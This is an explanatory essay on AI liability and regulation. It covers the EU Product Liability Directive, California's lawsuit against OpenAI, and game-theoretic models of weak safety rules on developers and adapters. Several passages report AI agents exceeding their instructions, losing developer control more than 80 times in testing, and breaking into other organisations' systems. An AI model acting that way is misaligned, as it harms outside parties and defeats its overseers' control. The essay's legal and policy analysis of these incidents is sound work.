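Safety rules set out what a company must do in advance, while liability law determines who pays when something goes wrong. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A person who suffers injury or property damage has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

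Under the old rules, a manufacturer could usually avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale. The new directive removes that defence for software that stays within the "manufacturer's control". A manufacturer has control if it modifies the product or supplies updates, authorises someone else to do so, or is able to supply updates. The defence also fails when the product is defective because it lacks an update it needed to stay safe.

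Suppose a company sells a health chatbot, and an update six months later makes it give dangerous advice about medicines. The company chose and delivered the update, so it can't defend itself by arguing that the chatbot was safe when the customer signed up. If the chatbot runs on a hosted model whose developer caused the fault, that developer may also be liable as the maker of a defective component.

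If an adapter downloads the weights, substantially changes the model without the developer's consent and sells the result, the directive treats the adapter as the manufacturer of the modified product. The developer remains responsible for defects the model had at release. The directive's preamble excuses a manufacturer that supplied a safety update if the owner didn't install it. This is fair to developers of open-weight models, since all they can do is publish a corrected version. The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

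*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that a court deciding whether a product is defective also has to consider the product's reasonably foreseeable uses and its ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer therefore can't rely only on how the product behaved before it was sold.

Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so Hugging Face couldn't have used it against OpenAI. A company in that position would need to rely on a contract or on national negligence law, under which it usually matters whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm.

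Legal scholars disagree about how foreseeable an AI system's mistakes are. Andrew Selbst, cited by Reed and colleagues, argues that many, perhaps most, AI errors are unforeseeable unless people can understand how the system reached its decision. Blycha and colleagues answer that a defendant needs to foresee only the kind of harm, not exactly how it happens. Once companies have published reports of agents exceeding their instructions, others can hardly claim that such behaviour was unimaginable. The second view is more convincing for leading developers, which have written many of those reports.

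### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes his office's claim that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

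California makes two claims against OpenAI, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The first, under the state's Unfair Competition Law, alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems. The second alleges that the company's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning it harms or endangers a whole community. Both rely on areas of law much older than generative AI.

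California says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which is more than the company had disclosed publicly. The figure is not a count of confirmed attacks on outsiders. The attorney general obtained it during an investigation in which his office subpoenaed OpenAI, so a state without access to the company's logs could still compel it to hand over information. But a regulator still depends heavily on the cooperation of the company it is investigating, and California accuses OpenAI of stonewalling.

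OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. According to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, OpenAI also pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards. Its objection to being singled out has some force as a complaint about fairness, because Anthropic's agents also broke into other organisations. But it is a weak defence on the facts, because other developers' failures don't show that OpenAI took enough care with its own tests.

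The case is easier to bring than most because OpenAI held every means of control during the tests, so no application builder or outside host shares the blame. If someone anonymous had modified an open-weight model and another company had run it, the state would first have had to work out whom to sue.

California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, but no court has ruled on its claims yet. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two companies named in the complaint, the penalties would total $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. The court could count violations very differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made from the alleged misconduct. But a court order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the money. OpenAI's staff would have to carry out such an order, and the state would need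 someone with access to the company's systems to check that they had.

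## A game-theoretic model of regulating developers and adapters

Lawmakers can place safety duties on the company that develops a model, on the companies that adapt it, or on both. A duty on one may change how much safety work the others do. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, analysed this with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. They found that a weak rule that applies only to adapters can leave the finished product less safe than no rule would.

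Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023) had already modelled the relationship between a developer and an adapter, without a regulator, in *Fine-Tuning Games*. In that game, the two bargain over how to share revenue and then invest one after the other in a model's performance. Because a regulator may want something other than what is most profitable, their later paper adds safety as a second quality and lets the regulator set a minimum for it.

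### The order of moves and the payoffs

The adapter in the game-theoretic model is a "domain specialist" that turns a general-purpose AI model into a product for one field. It may fine-tune the AI model or build an application around it.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| α0, β0 | Performance and safety when the developer has finished |
| α1, β1 | Performance and safety of the finished product |
| θG, θD | Minimum safety the regulator requires of the developer (the "generalist") and of the specialist |
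| δ | Developer's share of the revenue, between 0 and 1 |
| r | Revenue earned per unit of safety |
| c0, c1 | How expensive safety work is for the developer and for the specialist |
| UG, UD | Profit of the developer and of the specialist |

The game has four steps:

1. The regulator announces θG and θD.
2. The developer invests, bringing the model to α0 and β0, or withdraws.
3. The specialist sees the result and improves it to α1 and β1, or withdraws.
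4. The companies sell the product and divide the revenue. If either has withdrawn, both get nothing.

Each company's profit is its share of the revenue minus the cost of its own work. The model is easiest to solve when safety is the only quality that matters:

UG = δ × r × β1 − c0 × β0²

UD = (1 − δ) × r × β1 − c1 × (β1 − β0)²

Costs rise with the square of the amount of work, so doing twice as much safety work costs four times as much. The specialist pays only for what it adds to the developer's work.

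### Solving from the last move

The developer has to predict what the specialist will do, so the solution starts with the specialist. Without a rule, the specialist adds safety until one more unit would cost as much as it earns. Setting the derivative of UD to zero gives

β1 = β0 + (1 − δ)r / 2c1

If this falls short of θD, the specialist has to go up to θD or withdraw. It stays as long as its profit isn't negative, which requires

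β0 ≥ θD − √((1 − δ) × r × θD / c1)

The developer therefore has two main options. It can ignore the specialist's rule and choose the level that is best for itself, β0 = δr / 2c0. Or it can choose the lowest level that will keep the specialist in business, which is the right-hand side of the inequality above, or zero if that is negative. If the developer has its own minimum, it can't go below θG. It chooses the option with the larger profit.

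Suppose r, c0 and c1 all equal 1 and the companies share revenue equally. With no rule, the developer brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist adds 0.25, so the product's safety reaches 0.50. Each company earns 0.1875. Laufer and colleagues work out the first and last rows of this table, and the other rows come from applying their formulas to the same game.

| Rule | Developer's safety level | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
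|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist must reach 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

### Why the developer does less

A rule requiring the specialist to reach 0.49 changes what happens if the developer does no safety work, even though the unregulated product was already at 0.50. Without the rule, the specialist would stop at 0.25, revenue would halve, and the developer's profit would fall to 0.125. With the rule, the specialist has to do all the work up to 0.49, so the developer loses only 0.005 in revenue and saves 0.0625 in costs.

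Laufer and colleagues call this backfiring. In their own calculation for 0.49, the companies also renegotiate their shares once they know the rule, choosing the split that maximizes total profit. The developer's share rises from 50% to 87.75%, and the specialist makes no profit. The developer brings safety to 0.245, and final safety is still 0.49.

A fall from 0.50 to 0.49 is tiny, but a lower threshold can reduce safety more. With equal shares, the developer prefers to do nothing once the threshold passes 0.375, so a rule just above that level cuts safety by about a quarter. The rule has no effect below 0.375 and makes the product safer above 0.50.

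Laufer and colleagues also give an example with three specialists in different fields. A threshold of 1.2 on the specialists alone makes two of the three products less safe than they would be with no rule, and lowers the total safety of the three. Those two products must have been above 1.2 without the rule, since backfiring can't occur otherwise. In a revised version of the paper, all three products become less safe in the corresponding example.

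A "weak" rule here sets a threshold at or below what the companies would have reached anyway. The model assumes strict penalties, so "weak" doesn't refer to poor enforcement. The headline of Yildirim's (2026) report on the study, *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*, is too sweeping, because some weak rules change nothing and a weak rule on the developer alone doesn't backfire.

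### When both companies gain

Regulating both companies can increase their profits. In the last row of the table, final safety is double what it is without regulation, and each company's profit is a third higher.

This is possible because each company pays the full cost of its own safety work but gets only half of the revenue that work brings in, so both do too little. They could promise each other to do more, but the specialist moves last and would earn more by breaking its promise. Once the developer had raised its contribution to 0.5, the specialist would earn 0.313 if it added its usual 0.25, but only 0.250 if it kept its promise. The developer can foresee this, so it won't make the extra effort. Regulating both companies makes the promises binding, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

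Suppose the regulator requires each company to add an amount ε to what it would have done voluntarily. The developer's minimum rises by ε and the finished product's by 2ε. The changes in profit are then

Developer: δ × r × ε − c0 × ε²

Specialist: (1 − δ) × r × ε − c1 × ε²

Both are positive if ε is less than δr / c0 and less than (1 − δ)r / c1. In the worked case, ε must be less than 0.5, and the last row of the table uses 0.25. Above 0.5, the companies earn less than they would with no rule, although the product is even safer.

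With performance included, revenue becomes rα × α1 + rβ × β1, where rα and rβ are the prices buyers put on each quality. The developer's cost becomes

cαα × α0² + 2cαβ × α0 × β0 + cββ × β0²

The cost of the specialist's improvements has the same form, with its own coefficients. Working on safety raises the cost of improving performance if cαβ is positive and lowers it if cαβ is negative. For each company, let m be the smallest of √(cαα × cββ), cαα × rβ / rα and cββ × rα / rβ. Laufer and colleagues prove that some rule on the specialist will backfire if cαβ is below m for both companies. Some pair of rules will benefit both companies if cαβ lies between −m and m.

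The first condition ensures that both companies invest in safety as well as performance even without regulation. If buyers paid nothing for safety, the companies would do no safety work, and a weak rule could not make things worse. This may well be true of dangers that fall mainly on people who never bought the product, such as victims of a cyberattack.

In the table, a strict rule on the specialist alone also brings safety to 1. Adding a rule on the developer doesn't make that product safer, but it divides the work more cheaply and leaves the specialist with a profit. The table therefore supports regulating developers more for cost and fairness than for safety.

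### How far the assumptions hold

The model treats safety as a single number. The peer-reviewed version, *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (2026), defines safety as investment that reduces the probability or severity of harm, such as research into unsafe uses or filters in a product. But a medical product might need both to avoid inventing dosages and to refuse to help a poisoner, and extra work on one doesn't make up for neglecting the other. The number also measures investment, so a company that finds a cheaper way to prevent the same harm could appear to have made its product less safe.

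The developer also has to know the specialist's costs. At a threshold of 0.49, the specialist's profit is so small that if its costs were a little over 2% higher than the developer expected, it would withdraw and neither company would earn anything. A cautious developer wouldn't risk doing nothing in that case. At 0.38, the specialist could absorb costs about 30% higher, so the developer would still be tempted to do nothing even if it were fairly unsure of those costs.

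In this game, the specialist who adapts the AI model can make up any shortfall in safety by spending enough, and never makes the model less safe. Real fine-tuning can make a model less safe, which Laufer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote and leave for later work. If specialists can accidentally undo some of the developer's safety work, a rule on the developer protects less than the game suggests, and there is more reason to test the finished product.

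Finally, the game has only one developer, so a specialist cannot switch suppliers if the developer cuts its safety work. If a rival still offered a model at 0.25, the specialist could switch and earn 0.188 instead of 0.005. Competition between developers should therefore make backfiring less likely, at least for faults that a specialist can detect before choosing a supplier.

### Safeguards that only the developer can build

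Some safeguards, such as filtering the pre-training data, can't be added later. If all the safeguards that mattered were like this, the specialist couldn't add any safety, and β1 would equal β0.

The result for weak rules would then disappear. With the same numbers, the developer would choose 0.25 without regulation, so a rule below that level would change nothing. If the specialist had to reach 0.4, it couldn't sell the product unless the developer supplied a model at 0.4. The developer would supply it, because a profit of 0.04 is better than none. A rule on the specialist would therefore put pressure on the developer, but the developer would withdraw if the rule required more than 0.5.

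This works only if the specialist and the regulator can check the upstream safeguard, and a customer usually can't check data filtering. A regulator might use an overall score that combines upstream safeguards with ones a specialist can add, such as output filters. The developer could then skip data filtering, and the specialist could add enough output filters to reach the required score, but those filters would give no protection if someone stole the weights. For safeguards like data filtering, a rule should name the safeguard and apply directly to the developer.

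### The case for regulating adapters

The best reason to regulate adapters is that they know what the product is for. A mistake that hardly matters in a grammar checker can injure someone if it occurs in a medical screening tool, and the developer of the underlying model may not know about either product. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends basing rules on uses and their effects and relying on technical proxies sparingly. A rule on developers alone could also let an adapter profit from using a well-made model recklessly.

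In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer accepts that downstream companies understand the use best. He compares regulating only these companies to requiring restaurants to inspect every ingredient while leaving large suppliers unregulated, which gives the suppliers a reason to relax their own checks. He adds that a company making software for doctors can't easily find flaws inherited from the base model. These points strongly support placing some duties on developers, but adapters still need duties too. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* also recommends that regulators consider the whole chain of risk behind a use.

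A contract might have the same effect as a rule on the developer. The specialist could insist that the developer guarantee a minimum level of safety and pay compensation if the model falls short. Laufer and colleagues assume a simple split of revenue and note that other contracts might give different results. A large bank could probably negotiate such a guarantee, but a small software firm that buys access at a listed price could not.

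### A competing model

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) challenges the backfiring result with a model of one developer and several competing customers, such as travel agencies that use chatbots. The developer first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each customer. The customers next add their own safety training and then compete for sales.

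In this model, a minimum standard for either the developer or its customers raises investment in safety, and weak rules don't backfire. Competition generally leads customers to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The developer may invest too little because it doesn't receive the full benefit of its work. Strict rules reduce profits and may slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market.

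Tsoy attributes the disagreement to the earlier model's simpler costs and its lack of direct competition and bargaining. Bargaining in itself can't be the explanation, since Laufer and colleagues simulated 49,686 games with bargaining over shares and found backfiring under all three bargaining methods they tried. The timing of the bargaining may matter more. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies agree on shares before the developer invests, so the developer can cut its safety work without receiving a smaller share. In Tsoy's model, customers negotiate after the developer invests and can offer less for a model that needs more repair.

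Tsoy's order seems more realistic for faults that a customer can find by testing. When a fault is hidden, the customer has no reason to demand a lower price, and the developer can still save money at the customer's expense. Tsoy also limits the analysis to lower-impact errors, such as toxic remarks and unqualified advice, so it offers little reassurance about catastrophic misuse.

Neither model includes politics. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that a weak law might lead to a stronger one or might persuade people that they already have enough rules, and finds the evidence unclear. A law that backfired slightly at first could still be worthwhile if it led to a better one.

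Both papers are theoretical, and Laufer says his model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law. Researchers could look for the effect once the EU's duties for high-risk systems begin in December 2027, by comparing how much safety work developers do before and after that date on models that specialists use in regulated products. The comparison would be imperfect because the AI Act also regulates developers, and it would need spending records that companies have little reason to publish.
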